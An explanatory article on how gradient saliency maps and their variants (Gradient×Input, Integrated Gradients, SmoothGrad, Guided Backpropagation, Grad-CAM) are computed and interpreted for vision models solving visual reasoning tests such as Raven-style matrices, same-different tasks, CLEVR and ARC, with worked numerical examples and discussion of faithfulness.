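# Gradient saliency maps as explanations of how vision models answer visual reasoning tests

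## Visual reasoning tests and what a saliency map is asked to show

A gradient saliency map is an image that scores each pixel of a model's input by how strongly a small change to it would affect one of the model's outputs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed the method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) for networks that name the main object in a photograph. Researchers also make these maps for models that take visual reasoning tests, which are puzzles about how shapes or objects relate to one another. They use the maps to find out which parts of a puzzle drove an answer, and sometimes to explain how the model reached it.

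### The tests

The psychologist John Raven introduced his Progressive Matrices in 1936 as an intelligence test for people. Each puzzle is a 3×3 grid of images with the bottom-right one missing, and the test-taker picks the image that completes it, usually from eight candidates. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) calls the eight visible cells context panels and the candidates answer panels. Suppose the top row holds one, two and three squares, the middle row two, three and four, and the bottom row three, four and a gap. The correct answer panel has five squares.

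Raven drew his puzzles by hand, and there are too few of them to train a network, so researchers use programs to generate more. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, built PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices). Their program draws one to four rules per puzzle, each tying a relation such as "progression" to an attribute such as the number of shapes, and it can vary the remaining attributes at random as a distraction. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *RAVEN*, used more rules, an average of 6.29 per puzzle against 1.37 in PGM, and applied them along the rows. They kept the drawings plain (grey shapes, clean edges, no overlaps) so that the difficulty would lie almost entirely in the rules rather than in recognising the shapes. College students solved 84% of a sample of RAVEN puzzles, and the best network that Zhang and colleagues tested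 solved 59%. Later networks scored higher than the students, though Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that a network given only the answer panels also came close to a perfect score.

In a same-different task, an image contains two objects, such as two closed squiggles, and the model has to classify them as the same or different. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) compared this with ordinary recognition. A convolutional network, which sweeps small filters across an image, correctly labelled a photograph of a flute, but such a network failed to learn whether two curves matched even after millions of training examples. Later work qualified this result. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, confirmed that networks trained from scratch on squiggles do no better than chance. But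 a network trained first on captioned photographs and then on squiggles reached 99.6% accuracy on new squiggles and more than 95% on three other kinds of object. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks can also succeed through meta-learning, which trains them across many related tasks.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test that pairs computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions in English. One question is about the size of the cylinder to the left of the brown metal thing that is to the left of the big sphere. Every question comes with a small program that computes the answer from a description of the scene. For this question, the program finds the big sphere, goes left to the brown metal thing, goes left again to the cylinder, and reads off its size. The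 answers are hard to guess from the questions alone. A network that received no image scored about 12.5% on questions about colour, which is chance with eight colours.

In ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the test-taker has to produce an answer rather than choose one. François Chollet proposed it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), drawing on human tests such as Raven's, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) recounts. Each task has two to four pairs of coloured grids, each grid at most 30×30 cells, in which one unstated rule, such as "reflect the pattern left to right", turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The test-taker applies the rule to a new grid and has to get every cell right. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained a small vision network on ARC data alone and reached 54.5% on the first version of the test, or 60.4% with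 several networks combined, which is about the human average. General models have since scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, in November 2026, at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. However, language models usually receive ARC grids as text, as Hu and colleagues note, and nobody can draw a pixel map for a model whose input had no pixels.

All four tests differ from naming an object in where the evidence for the answer lies, which matters a great deal for saliency maps. In a photograph of a flute, most of the evidence for "flute" is where the flute is. Simonyan and colleagues relied on this when they turned their maps into object outlines and entered an object-location contest. Their network, trained on image labels without location data, had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for a winner that did train on locations. In a reasoning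 puzzle, the answer depends on how parts of the image relate, so no single part contains the evidence for it. The panel with five squares is right for the matrix above but wrong for one whose bottom row is five, four, gap. In a same-different image, replacing one squiggle changes the correct answer even though the other squiggle is unchanged.

### Models, logits and gradients

Two kinds of model take these tests. The older kind is a network trained on one test, with an output for each permitted answer. Barrett and colleagues designed one for PGM, the Wild Relation Network, whose structure shows how a score can depend on relations. A small convolutional network first turns each panel into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. For candidate *k*, the model then forms every pair (*y*, *z*) from the eight context panels and that candidate, passes each pair through a learned function *g*, adds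 up the results and passes the sum through a second learned function *f*:

*s*ₖ = *f*( Σ *g*(*y*, *z*) )

The model scores each of the eight answer panels and picks the one with the highest score. The newer kind of model, the general vision-language model, converts an image into tokens, the units it also uses for text, and processes the two together. It need not have been trained on matrix puzzles, and it answers in words.

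In both cases the network calculates a set of output numbers from pixel values. The score *s*ₖ is a logit, which is the number a model gives to one answer before a final step, the softmax, turns all the scores into probabilities. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total of all the results. If one answer panel has a logit of 4, another has 3 and the remaining six have 0, the first gets a probability of about 68% and the second about 25%. A vision-language model also has a logit for each token that could come next in its reply.

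The gradient of a logit is a list of partial derivatives, one per pixel, that measure how the logit responds to small changes in brightness. If raising one pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03, that pixel's derivative is about 3. A PGM puzzle has 16 panels of 80×80 pixels, so the gradient contains 102,400 numbers, all computed in one backward pass through the network. Roughly, a saliency map displays the sizes of these numbers as brightness or colour.

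A saliency map depends on whether one differentiates a candidate's logit or its probability. If the second panel's logit in the example above drops from 3 to 0, the first panel's probability rises from 68% to 89%, although its own logit is unchanged. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because a probability can rise just because other scores fall. In the Wild Relation Network, each candidate's logit comes from a separate pass, so the gradient of one candidate's logit is exactly zero on the other seven answer panels, while the gradient of its probability generally is not. Two correct maps of the same decision can therefore differ in whether they show that the rejected answers mattered.

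### Gaze and attention weights

Vision scientists use "saliency map" to mean a map of where people's eyes settle in an image, which they measure with eye trackers or predict from features such as contrast. Such a map describes viewers and carries no information about the network under study. If a gradient map resembles it, this shows at most that the network's output is sensitive to the parts of the image where people look.

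Attention weights are easier to confuse with saliency because they come from inside the model. A transformer, the design behind most current language and vision-language models, divides its input into tokens and repeatedly updates each one with information from the others. Attention weights set how much each token contributes to an update, and researchers often draw them as a heat map over the image or text. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, object that these weights describe a single point in the computation, where each token may already contain information from other tokens. In a matrix puzzle, by the middle layers, a token that began as part of the bottom row could hold mostly information from the top row. The gradient covers the whole path from input to output.

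The experiments behind this debate used text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. The first finding shows only that the two measures disagree, and the gradient-based one could be wrong. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided this problem by altering the attention weights and recording how the predictions changed. They reached the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy indication of importance, and found that gradient-based rankings sometimes better predicted the effect of an alteration. Bastings and Filippova conclude that a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, but add that a list of importance scores is an explanation "only in a very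 narrow sense".

### Sensitivity, reliance and strategy

Suppose a network given the matrix of squares picks the panel with five squares, and the map for that panel's logit is brightest on the two context panels in the bottom row and on the chosen answer. A researcher might draw any of three conclusions from this map.

The most modest claim is about sensitivity, that a small change to the highlighted pixels would change the logit. The plain gradient supports this by definition, but only for this image and for small enough changes. The claim is also less relevant to the puzzle than it looks, because the rule concerns the number of squares, and darkening one square by a shade of grey still leaves four in the panel.

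A reliance claim is the stronger claim that the answer depends on the content of the bottom row. If it is true, blanking the panel with four squares, or replacing it with a panel with two, should lower the logit or change the answer. The slope at the original image does not determine the effect of such large changes. A logit may be very sensitive to the edge of a square and hardly sensitive at all to the number of squares. The gradient can also be close to zero in a region on which the output depends heavily, because a function can level off. Bastings and Filippova make a similar distinction when they say that the gradient measures sensitivity, while whether an input mattered for a prediction also depends on its actual value. To support a reliance claim, researchers usually have to intervene, for example by ablation, which means removing or masking a region and measuring how the output changes.

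The strongest conclusion is a strategy claim, that the model reached its answer by a particular procedure. In this example, the claim might be that the network counted the squares in the bottom row and continued the series. Even perfect evidence that the network relied on that row would not rule out other procedures. The network might have measured the total dark area in each panel and extended that series, which gives the same answer as long as all the squares are the same size. Or it might have learned to choose the option with one more square than the panel to the left of the gap, using the rest of the row only as a weak check.

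The same-different results of Tartaglini and colleagues include a real case of this kind. They took a network pretrained on captioned photographs and trained one copy further on squiggles and another on coloured, textured shapes. On new coloured shapes, the squiggle-trained copy scored 99.1% and the shape-trained copy 100%. On squiggles, the squiggle-trained copy scored 99.6%, while the shape-trained copy scored 50.0%, which is chance. A badly placed cut-off between "same" and "different" explains only part of the shape-trained copy's failure. Further tests suggest that networks of this type tend to compare colour or texture unless their training images lack both. Given a pair of coloured shapes, both copies would nearly always answer correctly, and both would have to use both objects to do so. A map bright on both objects would be accurate for either copy but would not reveal that the shape-trained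 copy could not compare outlines.

Johnson and colleagues had the same worry about right answers in general, and chose the name CLEVR in reference to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching. The program attached to a CLEVR question lists steps that lead to the answer, but a model can answer correctly without carrying them out.

The evidence needed therefore depends on the claim a saliency map is used to support. A correctly computed gradient is enough to show that the model's output is sensitive to small changes in the image. Showing that the model relies on a region requires testing larger changes, and showing which strategy it uses requires evidence that distinguishes between procedures that use the same regions.

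### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map can also persuade people for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A saliency map contains only importance scores, so its faithfulness is limited to how well those scores match what the model relies on. Even a close match does not by itself establish the strategy the model uses to answer.

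Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions despite having no connection to how the model works. People can also misjudge saliency maps for matrix puzzles. A map that highlights the bottom row looks right because a person would study that row. If a network solves RAVEN from the answer panels alone, a faithful map would leave the whole matrix dark, and most viewers would think the map was broken.

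They also observe that tests of heat maps commonly assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. They do not endorse this assumption, and it fits puzzles badly. It fails for a same-different image because what one squiggle contributes to the answer depends entirely on the other.

Researchers have still not agreed on a measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions, and the conclusions can change with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had recommended asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. On that view, a method's good results on photographs of flutes and dogs are weak evidence that it is faithful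 on matrix puzzles, so it has to be tested on the puzzles themselves.

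## How the map is computed, and its main variants

Computing a basic saliency map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, then a few steps to turn the resulting gradients into a picture. Researchers make a choice at almost every step, and on puzzle images these choices can change which panel looks most important.

### From the image to the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues began with a model simple enough to read directly. Suppose the score for an answer is a weighted sum of pixel values:

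*S*(*I*) = *w*ᵀ*I* + *b*

Here *I* is the image as a list of pixel values, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and *w*ᵀ*I* is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, strongly influences the score, so the pixels can be ranked by the size of their weights, ignoring sign.

A deep network does not compute a weighted sum. Near any particular image *I*₀, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its score by one:

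*S*(*I*) ≈ *S*(*I*₀) + *w*ᵀ(*I* − *I*₀), where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

The weights are now the partial derivatives of the score, and they apply only to images close to this one. If 100 pixels each have a derivative of −0.2, darkening all of them by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.2. The approximation adds up the effects of separate pixels and leaves out every term in which two pixels act jointly. Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the score most.

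The derivatives are computed in two passes. In the forward pass, the network processes the puzzle as usual, and the values inside each layer are stored. The backward pass starts from the chosen output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Most of the networks discussed here contain ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. In the backward pass, a ReLU lets the gradient through if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. For example, if three ReLUs received 3, 2 and −1 in the forward pass, and gradients of 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1 arrive from the layer above, the gradients passed to the layer below are 0.4, −0.5 and 0.

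### The choice of target output

The backward pass must start from a single number, called the target output. For a multiple-choice puzzle, this could be the logit of the chosen answer, its probability or log-probability, or the difference between two logits.

In the Wild Relation Network, as already noted, the logit of answer A has zero gradient on answer panel B, while its probability generally does not. The size of the effect is easiest to work out for the log-probability. Writing *s*(A) for the logit of A and *p*(A) for its probability,

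log *p*(A) = *s*(A) − log Σₖ exp *s*(*k*)

and differentiating gives

∇log *p*(A) = ∇*s*(A) − Σₖ *p*(*k*) ∇*s*(*k*)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels and the sum runs over all the candidates, including A. Take three candidates with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only *s*(B) depends on the pixels of panel B, so the gradient of log *p*(A) there is −0.245 times the gradient of B's own logit. The context panels affect all three scores, and their gradients combine.

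| Target output | On answer panel A | On answer panel B | On answer panel C | On the context panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | ∇*s*(A) | 0 | 0 | ∇*s*(A) |
| Log-probability of A | 0.335 ∇*s*(A) | −0.245 ∇*s*(B) | −0.090 ∇*s*(C) | 0.335 ∇*s*(A) − 0.245 ∇*s*(B) − 0.090 ∇*s*(C) |
| Probability of A | 0.223 ∇*s*(A) | −0.163 ∇*s*(B) | −0.060 ∇*s*(C) | 0.665 times the entry above |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | ∇*s*(A) | −∇*s*(B) | 0 | ∇*s*(A) − ∇*s*(B) |

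The probability map is the log-probability map multiplied by 0.665, so the two look identical once scaled to the same brightness range. The logit map differs from both. A context pixel that raises all three logits at the same rate may be bright in the logit map, but it is dark in the other two because it doesn't change the probability of A.

Dividing the log-probability gradient on the context panels by 0.335 gives ∇*s*(A) − 0.731 ∇*s*(B) − 0.269 ∇*s*(C), which compares A with a weighted average of its rivals. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes the same property in photograph classifiers, where a backward pass from the softmax output gives a weighted contrast with the other classes and one from the logit does not. The model's confidence in A affects only the overall size of the log-probability gradient. If A's logit were 10 instead of 2, the factor of 0.335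 would fall below 0.0002, but the weights on B and C would stay the same.

A good argument against using logits alone comes from *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), which points out that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing any of the probabilities. For example, if one of two identical puzzle networks were modified to add the amount of ink in the top-left panel to all eight scores, both would still give the same answers with the same confidence. Their logit maps would differ in the top-left panel, but their log-probability maps would match.

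Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for a different task. They were generating an artificial image to maximise a class score and did not want the result to depend on suppressing other classes. In a multiple-choice test, why the model rejected the other options is part of why it chose its answer. A log-probability or a logit difference is therefore better for explaining why the model chose A rather than B, and a logit is better for the narrower question of what affects A's score.

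Descriptions of the method do not always distinguish these targets. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, first uses the gradient of the loss function, but its step-by-step recipe uses the gradient of the class score. The usual training loss is minus the log-probability of the correct answer, so the two gradients can produce different maps.

The zeros in the table also depend on the network's design. Barrett and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network and ResNet-50, a much deeper one, on all sixteen panels at once. In such a network, A's logit can depend on what is in panel B, so its gradient there is generally not zero. *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests* (2020) lists two later puzzle networks, CoPINet and LEN, that also consider all the candidates together. The output format is not enough to identify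 the design. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe a common arrangement in which a scoring module produces one logit per candidate before the softmax, but the layers below that module may already have compared the candidates. A dark panel B in a map of A's logit is therefore evidence about what ResNet-50 learned, whereas the Wild Relation Network's design guarantees it.

### From the gradient to a picture

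A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the target output, and a negative one means that darkening it would. Simonyan and colleagues displayed only the absolute values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that this gave clearer pictures for photographs, perhaps because a ball can be dark on a light background or light on a dark one, which reverses the sign. They add that the sign is informative when the objects always have the same colour, as in a collection of white handwritten digits. Matrix puzzles usually have dark shapes on white paper, which is a reason to keep the signs. A negative derivative on blank paper would mean that adding ink there would raise the target output, which the absolute value hides.

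A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest magnitude. Another rule adds the three together, so derivatives of 0.6, −0.6 and 0 give 0 instead of 0.6. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on this step and tried ten rules on CLEVR-style questions. Taking the largest magnitude worked best when they measured accuracy only by the ranking of pixels, while sums of squares worked best when they added up the scores inside the relevant object.

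Some steps used to compute saliency maps for photographs cause problems on matrix puzzles. Barrett and colleagues' convolutional networks receive the sixteen grey panels as separate channels, like the colour channels of a photograph. Taking the maximum over channels would merge all sixteen panels into one 80×80 map, and readers couldn't tell context panels from answer panels. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged each map over ten cropped and mirrored copies of the photograph. Cropping a matrix can remove panels, and mirroring it can turn an increasing row into a decreasing one.

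Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping extreme values at the 99th percentile, because a few very large derivatives can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. In a PGM puzzle with 102,400 pixels, the cap gives the top 1,024 pixels the same brightness. That is about a sixth of the pixels in one panel, so the cap may hide which of two panels has the largest derivatives.

To claim that one panel mattered more than another, a researcher also has to reduce the saliency values of each panel's pixels to a single number. The sum, the mean and the maximum can each rank a different panel first, as in this invented example of a single picture whose answer panels are smaller than its context panels.

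| Panel | Pixels | Sum of absolute values | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context panel with many shapes | 10,000 | **200** | 0.020 | 0.3 |
| Answer panel | 2,500 | 125 | **0.050** | 0.2 |
| Context panel with one small shape | 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 | **0.9** |

The sum favours large panels, and the maximum may depend on a single pixel. The sum and the mean rank panels in the same order when the panels are the same size, as they are in PGM. The score also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after adding. If a panel's positive derivatives total 100 and its negative ones total −100, it scores 200 if absolute values are taken before adding and 0 if they are taken after.

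### Gradient×Input

Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel:

*R*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

Multiplying each pixel's value by its derivative is meant to measure how much the pixel contributes to the score, whereas the derivative alone measures how fast the score responds to changes in the pixel. This makes sense for a weighted sum, because the products add up to the score minus the constant *b*, but in a deep network they generally do not. The method takes one backward pass, the same as the plain gradient.

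Smilkov and colleagues note that when the gradient is multiplied by the pixel value, a pixel with the value 0 can never appear in the map. If black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball, even if the network recognises it correctly. Most puzzles consist of dark strokes on white paper, so with black as 0 and white as 1, the map can highlight only the paper and any grey shapes, however strongly the network depends on the black strokes.

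The effect comes from how the file stores brightness, not from the network's behaviour. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with a network trained on handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. They made a second network for the same digits stored as −1 to 0, changing only the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. For a shift *m*, a constant *b* with weights *w* becomes *b* − *w*ᵀ*m*. The two networks gave the same output for every digit and had identical plain gradients, but their Gradient×Input maps differed. In a black-on-white puzzle, the second way of storing brightness makes white 0 and black −1, so the strokes reappear in the map and the white background disappears.

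Many image pipelines subtract the average brightness before the network receives the image. Arras and colleagues did not, but they expected that doing so would have improved their Gradient×Input maps by bringing CLEVR's grey background close to zero. On a mostly white puzzle, subtracting the average similarly brings the white background close to zero and leaves the strokes far from it. The map then tends to trace the drawing neatly, partly because the gradient is multiplied by the drawing itself. Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. A crisp outline in a Gradient×Input map is therefore weak evidence that the network used the shape.

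### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients partly for scores that level off, where the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. The method compares the image *x* with a baseline *x*′, a reference image that stands for the absence of information. It blends gradually from the baseline to the image, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each average by the total change in that pixel:

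IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The resulting scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′)

To prove this, let *g*(α) be the network's score for the blended image at α. By the chain rule, the slope of *g* is the sum over pixels of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) times the partial derivative of the score with respect to pixel *i*, taken at the blended image. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 shows that the IGᵢ sum to *g*(1) − *g*(0). For example, if a puzzle's correct answer has a logit of 4 for the original image and 1 for the baseline, the pixel scores add up to 3. The panel totals also add up to 3, as long as each is a sum of signed pixel scores.

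A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and advised checking this each time. Arras and colleagues required the total to be within 1% and allowed up to 30,000 steps per image.

For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline, since it contains no object and gives a score near zero. On a black-on-white drawing, this baseline has the same problem as Gradient×Input. A black stroke has the same value in the image as in the baseline, so (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) is zero and the stroke's attribution is zero too. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out more generally that, with a baseline of zeros, pixels at or near zero will never show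 up.

A small example shows how much such conventions matter. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two pixels, a black stroke pixel with weight −3 and a white paper pixel with weight 2.

| Method | Stroke pixel | Paper pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient×Input, black = 0 and white = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient×Input, black = −1 and white = 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0 | 2 |
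| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, mid-grey baseline | 1.5 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness in all three rows, so checking the total would not reveal that the strokes get zero attribution in one of them. A white baseline gives the strokes attribution but gives the blank paper exactly zero, so an empty space where a shape might have been can never receive any. This is a real drawback in puzzles whose rules concern the number or position of shapes. A mid-grey baseline avoids both exact zeros. Arras and colleagues, whose scenes have grey backgrounds, also got much better results from grey baselines than from a black one.

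Setting the baseline to the darkest value in the data, instead of to zero, keeps the shift in Kindermans and colleagues' first experiment from changing the map. But when they added a checkered pattern to all the images and adjusted the network to cancel it, the pattern appeared in the maps for both baselines. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor* proposes random noise as another baseline, but questions whether one baseline can suit every image.

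Matrix puzzles add two further difficulties. First, the advice to choose a baseline with a score near zero assumes that "no information" means "no evidence for any class". In an eight-way choice, a neutral image would give each answer a probability of 12.5%, and its logits could take any value as long as they were equal. Second, the blended images can interfere with the puzzle's rules. PGM includes rules about the greyness of shapes, and blending with black multiplies every brightness by α, so a row with brightness levels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 becomes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 halfway along. The network's gradients at that point are for a different row on a darker background, which it may never have encountered in training.

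A baseline can also be another meaningful input instead of a blank one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1) to show how the choice of baseline changes the result. From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each variable ½. From (1, 0), it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1, because only the second has changed. They regard both as valid answers to different questions. For the matrix of squares, the baseline could be the same puzzle with four squares in the chosen answer panel instead of five. All the importance would then fall on the pixels that differ, and the total would equal what the fifth square adds to the logit. This would answer a clear question, but a much narrower one than "what mattered in this puzzle?".

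Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms, formal properties that they think any attribution method should have. They show, for example, that among methods that follow a single path from baseline to image, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other work had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. These results don't determine which baseline to use, and for line drawings that choice may matter more than the path. Sundararajan and colleagues also say that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

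### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages them:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *M*(*x* + εⱼ), with each εⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Here *M* is the gradient or another gradient-based map. Smilkov and colleagues wanted to remove the speckle that makes plain gradient maps hard to read. They suspected that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, and showed a pixel whose derivatives changed considerably between two images that a person could not tell apart. They recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range and about 50 copies, which takes about 50 times as much computation as a single map.

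The meaning of the average depends on whether one takes absolute values before or after averaging the gradients. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score for an image is the original model's average score over noisy copies of that image. If one takes absolute values first, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. In either case, claims about sensitivity based on the map must be about a neighbourhood of images, not the original image alone.

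Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 photographs and found that SmoothGrad helped most when an object stood against a uniform background, as shapes in line-drawn puzzles do. They judged the maps by eye, so the finding shows that the maps look more coherent but not whether they are more faithful.

The noise suits puzzles less well. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining speckle to noisy pixels outside the valid brightness range, and reports that up to 12.62% of pixels fell outside it in its experiment. In a purely black-and-white drawing, where every pixel starts at one end of the range, half would. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that the noisy copies should stay between 0 and 1. Clipping the values would ensure this, but it makes black strokes lighter and white paper darker on average. With σ at 0.2, the strokes average about 0.08 and the paper about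 0.92.

Noise can also blur the attribute a rule depends on. PGM uses ten levels of grey, and if they are evenly spaced, neighbouring levels differ by about 11% of the range. Noise of 20% is larger than that difference at any single pixel. A network could still average the noise out over a large shape, but thin lines have fewer pixels to average. Arras and colleagues got their best results on CLEVR-style scenes with only 5% noise and 300 copies, which suggests that settings chosen on photographs need checking before use on puzzles.

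### Guided Backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed the backward pass itself. At each ReLU, Guided Backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit's forward input was negative, as usual, and also if the signal arriving from above is negative:

*R*(below) = *R*(above) × [*x* > 0] × [*R*(above) > 0]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, where the ordinary backward pass sent on 0.4, −0.5 and 0, the guided version sends on 0.4, 0 and 0. The method takes one backward pass. Springenberg and colleagues wanted sharper pictures of what activates a unit deep in the network, and got them by discarding the influences that would reduce its activity. They state that the result is not a true gradient, so it does not support claims about sensitivity the way the plain gradient does.

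Discarding negative signals removes evidence that is often needed to solve a puzzle. A network may reject an answer panel because it has one square too many, and the influence of the extra square would be negative. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a strict variant, which highlights a pixel only if some path from it to the output has active units and positive derivatives at every step. In black-on-white drawings, a filter that responds to a dark line has negative weights where the line should be and positive weights beside it. If the map shows only positive values, it highlights the paper along the edge of a stroke and leaves the stroke itself dark.

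Smilkov and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but was prone to failure, especially on images with uniform backgrounds. Its maps for different answers can also look almost the same. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph that contains both. If this also happened on a matrix puzzle, the map of the context panels would look much the same for every answer, so it would be little use for explaining why the model chose one over another.

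### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Such a layer contains a set of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly each learned feature is present at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues start from the logit and average its gradient over each feature map *A*ᵏ to get a weight for that feature:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏ(*i*, *j*)

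where *Z* is the number of positions in the grid. They then add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero:

*L*(*i*, *j*) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏ(*i*, *j*) )

Finally, they enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between grid points. The map is meant to distinguish between answers, so that "cat" highlights the cat and "dog" the dog. Computing it takes one forward pass and only part of a backward pass.

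Grad-CAM multiplies by feature strengths rather than pixel values, so it does not erase black strokes. Its weakness on puzzles is low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional grid is 14×14. If a 3×3 matrix fills an image 224 pixels wide, each grid cell covers 16 pixels and each panel is about 4.7 cells wide, so the borders between panels run through the fifth and tenth cells. Those cells mix content from two panels, and interpolation spreads the mixture further, so a bright patch near a border may belong to either panel.

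How serious this is depends on the network. The Wild Relation Network sends each panel through its small convolutional network separately, so Grad-CAM can compute a separate grid for each panel, and no cell crosses a border. Networks that take all sixteen panels as channels combine them in the first layer. Each cell in the last layer then corresponds to the same position in all sixteen panels, so Grad-CAM cannot show which panel mattered.

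Averaging the gradient over positions can also hide a relation. Suppose a feature map detects squares, and a square in the top row lowers the answer's logit as much as a square in the bottom row raises it. The two gradients cancel, the feature gets a weight of zero, and neither square appears. HiResCAM, a later variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, avoids this by multiplying each position by its own gradient instead of an average. Another variant, LayerCAM, includes earlier layers, which have finer grids. To address the coarse resolution, Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map and so has the same problems with negative evidence as that method. Setting negative totals to zero can also make every value in a Grad-CAM map zero, and Arras and colleagues had to discard some questions for this reason.

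The variants can disagree about a single decision. *Saliency Maps* applies three of them to a network that labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound". The plain gradient and SmoothGrad marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. Nobody can tell from the maps alone which is closest to the truth, and because the methods calculate different quantities, they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreements are informative about a model only if the methods share the same underlying choices, such as the baseline. Similarly, when comparing models, if one puzzle network's SmoothGrad map highlights the bottom row and another's Grad-CAM map highlights the top, the difference may come entirely from the methods.

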